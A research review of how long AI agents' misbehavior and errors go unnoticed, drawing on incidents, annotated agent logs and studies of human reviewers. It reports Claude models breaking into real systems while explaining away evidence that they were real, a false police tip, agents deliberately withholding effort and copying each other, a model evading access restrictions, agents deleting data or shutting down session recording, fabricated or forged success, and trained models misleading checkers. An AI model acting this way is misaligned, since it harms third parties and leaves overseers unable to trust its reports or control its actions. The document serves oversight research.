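In July Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had told the models they were in a simulation and they had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. In September Anthropic revised this explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they had written.

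The strongest evidence against the original explanation came from Mythos 5. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model each result it had received during the incident, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly recognized such signs in only about 1% of its actions.

The researchers also replayed parts of the run with clearer evidence that the internet was real. Mythos 5 then acknowledged more often that it might be attacking real systems, but went ahead about as often as before. When it was told in a message that the machine was live and on the public internet, it always abandoned its original route to uploading the package, though in 22% of the replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model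 interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuing the task.

This explanation isn't certain either. The edited replays couldn't reproduce the original environment perfectly, AI graders classified most of the results, and Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading. But the July explanation, that the model simply believed what it was told, would have been a poor guide to what needed fixing, because it implied that correcting the network settings would solve the problem. If the model tends to explain away evidence, the fault can appear in other settings, and newer models may share it. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved harmfully about 30% of the time.

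Anthropic found the break-ins on July 24 but did not publish an account of them as misbehavior by the models until September. Tracing the fault to its cause took weeks, even though the company had the full transcripts and knew which runs to study.

The replays also suggest that length can make misbehavior more likely. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder to stay within the exercise was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. Like Brooks, Mythos 5 had built up a context that made a false belief seem reasonable, while a fresh reader could see the problem at once. Someone checking long work may therefore do better to show pieces of it to a person or model that hasn't read the rest, at least when checking for obvious problems.

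### A short task that went unnoticed for ten weeks

On July 18, 2026, a smaller Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of the job, which was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". One of the pages had a police tip form, and the model filled it in as if it had seen someone near the scene. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but didn't prohibit submitting forms.

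Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). That was 72 days after the model sent it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7, and that they then found it in their records, marked as spam. The spam filter prevented harm by keeping the false tip away from investigators, but it also removed the best chance that somebody outside Anthropic would notice it. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

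Filling in a web form is a short task, and anyone who read that part of the log could have seen the problem, so the length of the work can't explain the 72 days. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) groups the tip with cases that had minimal real-world impact. A developer may take longer to find such cases if it searches for the most dangerous behavior first.

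### Agents that people caught sooner

In one of Anthropic's research projects, several agents withheld effort for three days before anyone noticed. The company disclosed the case in its August 2026 Risk Report, and *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, a commentary on that document, describes it. Researchers had asked a group of Claude agents to find training data that looked harmless to monitors but would make a model misbehave. The agents shared a notebook, and an automated system scored their data. One agent became uneasy about the task, although it recognized the work as legitimate safety research. It decided to stop looking for new techniques and only refine existing ones, and wrote this in the notebook. Other agents read the note and did the same.

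The scores continued to look normal. After three days, a researcher thought progress was slower than it should have been, opened the notebook and found the explanation. The agents had recorded their decision there in plain language, but the researchers had been following the scores. If the agents had left their reasons out of the notebook, it would have been much harder to tell whether progress was slow because of their decision or because the problem was difficult. The researcher also needed some idea of how fast the work should have gone, which people may not have when agents take on research that nobody has tried before.

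The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, caught a problem about as quickly. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that acted against real people and organizations during a cybersecurity test. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and disabled some of their safety filters. According to the technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), the activity ran from July 25 to July 28, 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that AISI noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems on July 28. Its investigation found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected.

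This is the closest to a matched comparison, because AISI and Anthropic gave the same model the same kind of exercise. AISI took at most four days to discover the misbehavior, while Anthropic took at least 85 to discover its earliest incident. Watching the network traffic clearly helped AISI. But the misbehavior also occurred in 8% of AISI's runs, compared with about 0.004% of those in Anthropic's July review, so AISI had many more chances to notice it. AISI's staff may also have been unusually alert, since OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in only a week earlier.

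OpenAI's account of its long-running model, published on July 20, 2026, is the best example of people catching misbehavior in work that could last for days. While a limited group of staff used the model under monitoring, it worked around restrictions that earlier models would have accepted. OpenAI's tests before the internal release had not revealed this behavior. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added a monitor that follows a whole run and can halt it. When OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity.

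In one case, the model had instructions to share its results only on the company's internal messaging system. It spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access, then posted the results on a public website. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other researchers had already seen it, and at least six later record-setting entries in a public programming contest built on the idea.

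OpenAI doesn't give the dates of these actions or of their discovery, so "quickly" could mean minutes or days. The account shows that close monitoring can reveal unwanted behavior in long runs before a wider release, but not how much of it the monitoring missed.

### The delays side by side

The table includes the AISI test because it involved one of the same models as Anthropic's incidents.

| What happened | Run length | Date of act | Date of discovery | Who found it | What prompted the look |
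|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattered users | Ordinary chats | From April 24, 2025, or earlier | April 25, 2025 | Users | Replies that read oddly |
| ChatGPT reinforced delusions | Days or weeks of chat | Start unknown | In the press May 4, 2025; OpenAI acknowledged it August 4 | Relatives and journalists | Changes in users' behavior |
| ChatGPT's safeguards weakened | Very long chats | Start unknown | OpenAI acknowledged it August 26, 2025 | OpenAI | Experience "over time" |
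| Three Claude models broke into real systems | 10 to 34 hours | Earliest in April 2026 | July 24, 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI's disclosure |
| Early Opus 4.6 broke into real systems | 10 to 34 hours | January 2026 | August 2026 | Anthropic | Gathering transcripts for METR |
| Haiku 4.5 sent police a false tip | One web form | July 18, 2026 | September 28, 2026 | Anthropic | Reading test logs |
| Claude agents withheld effort | At least three days | No date given | Three days later | A person at Anthropic | Slow progress |
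| Agents acted against real targets in AISI's test | Up to four days | July 25 to 28, 2026 | July 28, 2026 | AISI | Unusual data transfers |
| OpenAI's long-running model evaded restrictions | Hours or longer | No date given | No date given | OpenAI | Monitoring of limited use |

### How far the comparison holds

The delay for the GPT-4o update is the time OpenAI took to discover a recurring behavior, while the delays for the Anthropic incidents are for single errors. Some GPT-4o users probably still don't know that the model's praise for their plan meant nothing. Before Anthropic discovered the break-ins, it already knew something about the behavior behind them, because it had described milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness in the documents that accompany its model releases. For example, Claude Fable 5 had justified fixing prices in a business simulation after earlier calling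 the practice unethical. If both are measured as delays in discovering a recurring behavior, the chat and agent cases are closer together than they appear in the table.

Undiscovered incidents also distort the comparison, and probably make very long discovery delays look rarer for agents than they are. A list compiled in December 2026 can include an incident from January 2026 only if someone discovered it within eleven months, while a fault from 2023 could have taken three years to discover and still be on the list. Since agents began doing day-long work only recently, any of their faults that take two years to discover are still unknown.

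The list also underrepresents quick discoveries. If an agent edits the wrong file and its user notices five minutes later, the user restores the file and nobody writes a report. Most wrong answers in chat also go unreported. The cases on the list were serious, embarrassing or useful to the company describing them. OpenAI presented its long-running model as evidence for iterative deployment, so it had a reason to choose examples that its monitoring had caught. Anthropic published several examples that reflect badly on its monitoring. But a company that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts and publishes the results will have more late discoveries to report than one that doesn't search, so these examples don't show that Anthropic's monitoring is worse.

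The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that Anthropic withheld one incident entirely from its public Risk Report. Claude, which Anthropic had asked to review a draft, rated that incident among the most informative about how well the company's models were aligned.

Most of the agent cases come from tests and internal research, which differ from customer use in ways that could make discovery either faster or slower. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the main result is whether the model got the flag, and nobody needs the rest of its work, whereas a paying customer would at least look at the product. Customers also get safeguards that Anthropic had switched off for the tests. Anthropic found that the cybersecurity filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But Anthropic had kept the transcripts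 of its tests and could search them months later, whereas a customer who keeps no transcripts may never find out what an agent did. Anthropic had a similar problem when an internal agent deleted a large number of computing jobs in a setting without full logs. According to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, the company could no longer establish exactly what the agent had intended.

Discovery was also slow in the short cases, which suggests that task length is not the main cause. The police tip took 72 days, and a fault that didn't involve an agent took eleven months to discover, longer than any of the four break-ins. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone make biological weapons did not run on the company's contractor platforms. About 50,000 people generated 133 million exchanges there, according to The Next Web, and most of the conversations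 were short. A configuration error had turned off both the filters and the logs that would have shown what they missed. A later review found no clearly concerning misuse, but Anthropic concluded that there were more likely to be "other, similar issues unknown to us".

In the chat cases that took a long time to discover, the trouble developed over very long conversations, which users read as they happened. Discovery was slow because these users had come to trust the model, and because the people who could see the harm often couldn't see the text. These cases therefore don't fit the usual explanation for why length matters, which is that nobody reads the middle of a long job.

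A better predictor of how quickly the misbehavior was discovered in these cases is whether it changed something a person was already watching. ChatGPT's users were watching its replies, AISI was watching its network traffic, and a researcher at Anthropic had expectations about the pace of a project. In the agent cases that took longer to discover, nothing that anyone was watching changed. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts Anthropic's argument that its monitoring would reveal serious misbehavior, because the company noticed the break-ins only after OpenAI's disclosure led it to look. This objection is fair for the period before July. Anthropic has since added monitors that can block actions during a run, and in its own tests they reliably caught the behavior from the incidents.

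Length probably still contributes, because people who can't read 34 hours of work rely on scores and summaries instead. But an organization with a million short runs could also rely on them and miss just as much. These incidents don't show how much is due to the length of each run and how much to the number of runs, because Anthropic's runs were both long and numerous.

Anthropic may already have the data for a better test. For each case of misbehavior found in its scan of 481 million transcripts, however minor, it could publish the length of the run, the date, how heavily it had sampled runs of that kind, and whether anyone knew about the case before the scan. If people had already noticed most of the misbehavior in ten-minute runs but little of it in ten-hour runs sampled equally often, that would be good evidence that length itself delays discovery.

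## Annotated agent logs: the gap between an error and its first visible sign

Incident records include only misbehavior that someone noticed. Researchers can reduce this bias by collecting agent runs, including ones nobody complained about, and reading each in full. A person or an AI model marks the first error, then follows its effects until a visible sign of trouble appears or the run ends. This measures the first stage of discovery delay, the time between an error and its first visible sign.

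*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent at a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. It then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply, until the run ended after 22 minutes. Someone who opened the log near the end would see only an agent waiting for a slow colleague, and would have to read from the beginning to see the mistake.

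### After the first mistake

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,518 agent runs from three sets of test tasks. Agents fixed reported problems in real software projects in 565 runs, worked at a computer's command line in 1,851 (which the researchers call computer use), and analyzed biological data in 102.

A step counted as an error only if it met three conditions. The agent had to commit to a decision that changed something, so reading a file didn't count. The decision had to be wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time. And it had to take the agent off every path that could solve the task, even if the agent later returned to one. The earliest such step was the first mistake. In the hospital example, the join that dropped patients would count only if the agent had seen enough of the data to know better.

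Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step the first mistake was in. A kappa of 0 means two people agree no more often than chance, and 1 means they always agree. For the biology runs, annotators also saw suggestions from AI judges, which may have raised agreement.

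Agents recovered from their first mistake and solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that had one. In 38.5% of those runs, they never noticed the mistake, according to AI judges that read the rest of each run. When agents did notice, an error message had usually alerted them. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught the mistake in only about one run in seven. Rahman and colleagues describe the recovery and noticing rates as directional because they rest on smaller samples than the main findings. The software and command-line runs used models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and newer models may notice more of their mistakes.

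One wrong step often led to another. In software tasks, agents got 3.0% of steps wrong after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer-use tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of this clustering probably reflects tasks that were too hard for the agent throughout, but many later errors built on earlier ones. AI judges classified 58% of the mistakes in the first third of a run as new, but only 39% of those in the last third.

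In 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct, so Rahman and colleagues classed the failure as silent. (One of their charts gives 83.5%.) This figure includes the runs, about 43% of all failures, in which the annotators found no single mistake to mark. Those runs are silent by definition, because every step in them counts as correct, including the last. Without them, the silent share would be roughly 70%.

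A correct last step doesn't always mislead the user, since that step may be the agent admitting it couldn't finish the job. Other agents claim success, and some invent evidence for it. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,184 failed command-line runs and reports fabricated success in 26% of them. The fabrication usually began once the agent could no longer recover, so the most misleading part of a log may well be its ending, which is also the part a busy user is most likely to read.

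### Harm in runs that passed

Rahman and colleagues also looked for dangerous actions, including in runs where the agent had solved its task. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project, so it deleted the largest directory it could find, which was the only copy of a long-running experiment. The build then succeeded, and the run counted as solved. Another agent shut down the process that was recording its session, and its run also counted as solved.

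An AI judge found 65 unsafe actions across all the runs. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent didn't acknowledge any risk. The most common were overwriting files, deleting data and destroying databases. Irreversible, destructive actions were rare in successful runs. Of roughly 1,150 solved runs, one AI judge found 3 that contained such an action and another found 14. The true number is uncertain, but even the higher count is only about 1.2% of solved runs.

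Rare harm of this kind could still take a long time to discover. A user whose program works has little reason to read the log, and may learn of the deletion only when somebody needs the missing file. A keyword search missed 77% of the unsafe actions. The annotators labeled 54% of the unsafe actions as correct steps, presumably because an action can destroy data and still bring the task closer to completion. Someone who checks only whether each step helps with the task could read the whole log and miss these actions.

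Some other agents faked success by writing placeholder solutions or forging a passing check. They did this most often in open-ended, science-style tasks that had no automatic check to expose the fake.

### Feedback mattered more than length

Software agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes, yet solved 72% of the tasks in which they made one. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks in which they made them. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. In software, tests can expose an error the agent missed and confirm that a fix worked. Command-line tasks offered less feedback of this kind, so an agent could notice an error but fail to find a working fix.

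Noticing a mistake made almost no difference by itself to whether agents recovered from it. Software agents recovered in 76% of cases whether or not they had noticed the mistake. (This comparison covers a slightly different set of runs from the 72% figure.) Computer-use agents recovered in 18% of cases when they noticed and 16% when they didn't. Getting an agent to reflect on its work may therefore achieve little unless the agent can also test its corrections.

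Length can't explain the contrast, because the software runs averaged 28 steps and the computer-use runs averaged 33. The biology runs averaged only 10 steps, but their agents did badly at both noticing errors and recovering from them. That result is tentative because there were only 102 biology runs. The three sets of tasks also differ in difficulty and in the models used, so feedback may not be the whole explanation. A better experiment would give agents the same software tasks with and without access to the project's tests.

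If feedback is the main cause, errors in a ten-hour programming job with frequent tests could come to light sooner than errors in an unchecked ten-minute data analysis. But the tests would have to check for those errors. The hospital program passed all of its tests because none of them counted the patients.

### Whether AI judges can find the mistake

People can't read every long run, so Rahman and colleagues tested whether AI models could find the first mistake for them. They gave six models the failed runs and compared each model's answer with the annotators' label. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on software, finding the exact step in 26.8% of runs, and GPT-5.5 did best on computer use, with 32.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 found the exact step in 7.2% of software runs. The models were often close, however, and GPT-5.5 came within three steps of the mistake in 48.7% of software runs.

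Judging whether a run had failed at all was easier, but the judges had opposite biases. On software, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failed runs, and 61% of the runs it flagged had failed. That 61% is only modestly better than flagging every run, since 51% of the runs in the test had failed. Claude Opus 4.6 raised fewer false alarms but caught only 32% of the failures.

Accuracy was lower on longer runs. The best judge found the first mistake in 63.2% of the short biology runs, more than twice the best score on software. But biology and software differ in more than length. Rahman and colleagues write that accuracy also declines within each domain, but their paper has an unfilled placeholder where the chart should be. Other studies do give such a breakdown. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs with a median length of 145 steps. People marked the earliest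 unrepaired error that led to each failure. The researchers then tested two ways for an AI model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to find that error. In the first, the model read the whole log at once. In the second, it summarized parts of the log, used the summaries to choose suspicious steps, and went back to the original text of those steps and any instructions behind them.

| Steps in the run | Exact step found, reading the log at once | Exact step found, searching via summaries |
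|---|---|---|
| 10–63 | 21.4% | 34.8% |
| 64–129 | 6.2% | 18.5% |
| 130–172 | 2.8% | 21.2% |
| 173–220 | 0.9% | 18.6% |
| 221–728 | 1.9% | 23.6% |

Reading the whole log at once almost stopped working on long runs. The search also did worse on runs longer than 63 steps, but did not keep getting worse beyond that. The effect of length therefore depends partly on how the judge reads the log. The mix of tasks also changes from row to row, so length may not explain the whole decline.

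Part of the decline also comes from longer runs having more steps to choose from. Suppose a judge can always narrow the mistake down to a tenth of the run, then guesses among the remaining steps. In a 30-step run, it chooses among three steps and is right a third of the time. In a 300-step run, it chooses among 30 and is right about 3% of the time, even though it narrowed the search by the same proportion. Someone debugging the longer run would still have ten times as many steps to read.

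Most other studies also find that accuracy at locating errors falls as runs get longer. In *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), the existing methods tested fell from 35–50% accuracy on short runs to below 15% on long ones, while the paper's own method stayed above 20%. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), accuracy at finding the first error dropped by 11 to 22 percentage points on the longest quarter of runs. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) found no clear relationship between length and accuracy in one set of mostly short runs, which it tested with a small model. In another set, it found that the exact step where the error occurred was particularly hard to locate in very long runs.

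People also agree less about where a long run went wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' study, pairs of annotators chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of pairs chose steps more than 20 apart. Experts then reviewed the disagreements. Qi and colleagues used a measure similar to Cohen's kappa and found agreement of 0.91 on customer-service runs of about 29 steps, but 0.67 on programming runs of about 120. Some of the judges' apparent errors on long runs may therefore be reasonable answers that differ from the official label. If several early decisions contributed to a failure, there may be no single correct step.

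### A small model trained for the job

Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a much smaller model, to find mistakes. It has 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and can run far more cheaply than the large judges. They first trained it on 1,904 software and computer-use runs, each with a written explanation of which steps were right or wrong. They then trained it further on the same runs by rewarding verdicts that matched the labels.

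The reward had to keep Scout from approving every step. Most steps in a run are correct, so a judge that approves them all is right most of the time but catches no errors. For failed runs, the researchers multiplied the share of correct steps that Scout approved by the share of wrong steps that it caught. Approving everything scores 1 × 0 = 0 on this part of the reward. A smaller part depended on whether Scout identified the run as failed.

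According to Rahman and colleagues, Scout locates mistakes better than the large models and can also do so in biology runs, which it never saw in training. The scores they report for Scout measure a related skill, choosing the best of several attempts at the same task. On command-line tasks, choosing with Scout gave a success rate of 90.2%, compared with 84.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 81.8% for a single attempt. On software tasks, Scout reached 78.0%, compared with 77.4% for the best large judge. Scout's leads over the large models amount to about five tasks out of 89 and three out of 500.

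These results are only indirect evidence that Scout finds mistakes, because a judge can choose a good attempt without knowing where a bad one went wrong. They do suggest that training on a few thousand labeled runs can make a small judge competitive with much larger ones, at least on work that resembles its training data. The runs in this study had at most 200 steps, so the results don't show whether such a judge would do as well on runs lasting days.

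### How far the error travels

Wang and colleagues measured the gap between a fault and its symptom in 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In the 88 runs with usable timings, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap was 67% of the run's length. These runs were short, so the median gap was only 5.5 steps, although the longest gap was 126.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the log contained evidence against the error before the failure. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven of those runs. In 41, an agent received the evidence but never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One agent whose job was to check results noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. A problem was flagged in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agents changed their next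 action but still relied on the same false assumption.

Claude, an AI model, did all the annotation. Each copy read one complete run and followed a four-page protocol. Wang and colleagues have no figures for how often people would agree with Claude, and Rahman and colleagues' results give reason for caution, since a Claude model was the weakest of their six judges on software. The only outside check compares Claude's choices with those of people who had previously marked the decisive mistake in the same 88 runs. Claude's choice fell within one step of theirs in 59% of the runs. Claude often chose an earlier step, partly because it looked for the origin of the false belief, while the people had looked for the step whose correction would have saved the run.

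The 67% figure also depends on what counts as a symptom. Wang and colleagues counted the symptom as the step where the agents gave their wrong final output, or the end of the run if they gave none. An early error will therefore nearly always have a large gap before its symptom, even if a careful reader could have seen a warning soon after the error.

Zhao and colleagues measured the time to the first observable sign instead, such as an error message or a failed check. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and people made the final decision on each one. In runs with a median length of 27 steps, the decisive error came at a median of step 7 and the first sign at about step 16. By these figures, the gap is about a third of the run. In one case, an agent tried to enter a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without a message, so the agent built an entire website in the wrong place and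 learned of the problem only at step 23, when it tried to save its work.

Half of the runs had passed the point of no return by about step 12, before the first visible sign of an error typically appeared. Early mistakes are much harder to recognize as they happen than in hindsight. An AI model that read each run only up to a given step flagged fewer than 9% of failures before the point of no return.

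These gaps come from failed runs, so they exclude errors that agents corrected in time. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error, and that a recovery typically took five steps, so the average error probably becomes visible sooner than the 67% figure implies. But the median of step 16 excludes the best-hidden failures, those that never produced a visible sign.

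### From 20 minutes to 30 hours

If the gap stays at 67% of the run, it lasts 13 minutes in a 20-minute run and 20 hours in a 30-hour run. Wang and colleagues studied short runs, so we can't tell from their results whether the gap grows in proportion to the length of the run. It could instead stay roughly constant, for example if the agent runs a thorough test every 15 minutes.

| Assumption | Gap in a 20-minute run | Gap in a 30-hour run |
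|---|---|---|
| 67% of the run, as in Wang and colleagues | 13 minutes | 20 hours |
| A third of the run, as in Zhao and colleagues | 7 minutes | 10 hours |
| Constant | 13 minutes | 13 minutes |

Wang and colleagues' data weakly support the idea that the gap grows in proportion to the length of the run. In one group of runs, the median length was about 9 steps and the median gap was 5. In another, the medians were 33 and 18, so the gap was a little over half the length in both groups. But the groups came from different systems, and a gap that usually lasts until the end of the run will naturally be longer in longer runs.

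In Zhang and colleagues' longer runs, the error that caused the failure came at no consistent point. It came on average a quarter of the way through programming runs that averaged 287 steps. In travel-planning runs of 166 steps it came 60% of the way through, which was proportionally later than in web-browsing runs of 59 steps. Qi and colleagues also found that decisive errors often came in the middle or later, because agents spent the early steps gathering information. The kind of work seems to affect the error's timing at least as much as the number of steps does. Steps also take different amounts of time, so the same share of steps could take a few minutes or most of a day.

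Even a reliable figure for the gap inside a run would not measure how long a user takes to discover an error, because a sign can appear in the log at hour ten without anyone seeing it. A user who looks only at finished work can't discover an error before the run ends. If the error occurs 18% of the way through, that user waits at least 16 minutes in a 20-minute run and almost 25 hours in a 30-hour run.

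After a run ends, its errors can go unnoticed for much longer than the run itself took. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, documented 22 silent failures over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system with about 40 scheduled jobs. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. The system had 4,286 automated tests, but a person reading its output caught about 70% of the failures. In one case, a web error page got into the material for a daily digest, and the model turned it into a confident report about a crisis at Hugging Face.

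Wu ran the system alone with help from Claude and included only failures that someone eventually found and explained, so other systems may have very different delays. Still, the shortest delay, 13 hours, was 60 times the 13-minute gap calculated for a 20-minute run. Even a 20-hour gap would have lengthened the 60-day delay by less than 2%.

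## Experiments on people checking agents' work

A warning sign in a log leads to faster discovery only if somebody looks at it and recognizes that something is wrong. Researchers have tested how well people recognize problems by giving them an agent's work and asking whether it is right. In the study that measured this most directly, people spent about four minutes on each task and missed nearly half of the wrong answers.

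### Three studies of a web-browsing agent

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants supervised an agent called Magentic-UI while it did three web browser tasks at the same time. Together they got one of nine attempts wrong when ordering a pizza, five of ten when listing every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and ten of twelve when calculating a family's savings from annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. These counts exclude attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors.

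In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Others saw a warning sign but didn't act on it. One realized that the agent wasn't using the official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

The second study compared three summaries of a finished run: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a short text linked to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants identified 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist. The checklist was the slowest, at about nine minutes per wrong answer. Each summary came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, but an agent can follow a reasonable plan and still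 get a step wrong. This kind of mistaken approval could matter more for long runs, which few people can check without a summary.

For the third study, the researchers built a new display that linked each item on the checklist to the matching steps in the log. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with the original display and four with the new one, and had about five minutes per task. Half of the answers were wrong.

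| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts, calculated from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report, show that the new display didn't help people catch more errors. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from people accepting two right answers that had been rejected with the original display.

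The paper reports these differences as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. People caught errors 41 seconds faster with the new display, and individual times typically varied by about 62 seconds, so g is −0.65. If the times follow a bell curve, the average check with the new display was faster than about three-quarters of checks with the old one. The effect was 0.85 on confidence when people missed an error, but only 0.18 on accuracy.

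With so few people, all of these figures are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved includes zero, so the display may not have saved any time. The interval for confidence runs from 0.01 (almost no effect) to 1.88 (a very large one). It is this wide because the comparison is between only 11 missed errors and 11 others. The interval for accuracy includes both a moderate loss and a large gain.

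If the effect on confidence is real, it could lengthen delays, because confident users may be less likely to check the work again later. The display may have raised their confidence by putting a green check mark beside a requirement whenever the log wrongly recorded it as met. Haste doesn't seem to explain the missed errors, since people using the new display spent slightly longer on those than on the errors they caught.

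### Whether training makes errors harder to see

Wentworth worried that training on human approval removes only the faults people notice. An experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, seemed to confirm this. They trained two small models and had people judge outputs from before and after training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge a program, and could run it on tests they wrote themselves.

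Training made the models more convincing but hardly more accurate. The share of wrong answers that readers approved rose from 41% to 65% under one version of the training and from 47% to 70% under another. The share of wrong programs approved rose from 30% to 48%. Students spent an average of 558 seconds on a program from the trained model and 540 on one from the original, so the rise did not come from less effort. But the trained model's code was harder to read, so they relied more on their own tests. People in a pilot had written only two or three simple tests per program, and to imitate this, the researchers had rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available.

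Later work has cast doubt on the cause. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the training code and found that it cut the passages so short that, in about 86–88% of cases, the model couldn't have worked out the answer from what was left (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, ICLR Blogposts, 2026). The reward model, which scored the answers during training, was not given the passages. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer earned higher rewards for worse answers.

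Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the tests on people. In the LessWrong version of their critique, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if similar cuts explained most of the effect on programs. Wen's team replied that many companies also train on shortened texts, and that real checkers have no time to read long documents either. Both points are reasonable, but the original paper had presented its training as standard practice and hadn't mentioned the cuts. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training hides errors from people. Chandna and colleagues still accept that training on users' own ratings has misled people in real products.

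The critique doesn't affect the finding that, before this training, readers with three minutes approved more than 40% of the wrong answers. Small groups of readers with no time limit had determined the correct answers, so more time probably helps, but Wen and colleagues didn't vary the checkers' time or skill.

### Planted faults in code

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tested whether people catch faults that automatic checks don't expose. Participants used a coding agent to write single Python functions. Some of the agent's code was correct, some had a blatant defect that made the supplied checks fail, and some had a silent defect that they missed, such as a mistake in an unusual case. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. Wang and colleagues summarize what appears to be the same study, with 36 participants. Participants were confident even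 as they missed silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that could reveal the particular fault.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment by Singh and colleagues, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code change. Developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was more complex. Telling them that an AI or a person had written the change had no clear effect.

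The label saying who wrote the code mattered more in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 111 students and 14 professionals chose between two fixes for a security hole. Some switched to the other fix when told that a person had written it, although AI models had written both. The study measured which fix participants preferred, not whether they could find a fault.

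Some faults that reviewers miss can be found in the code they reviewed. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on real bugs, including some that people had found only after merging the change into the main program. Claude Opus 5's five most important findings covered 64% of the bugs people found after merging, compared with 80% of those they caught before.

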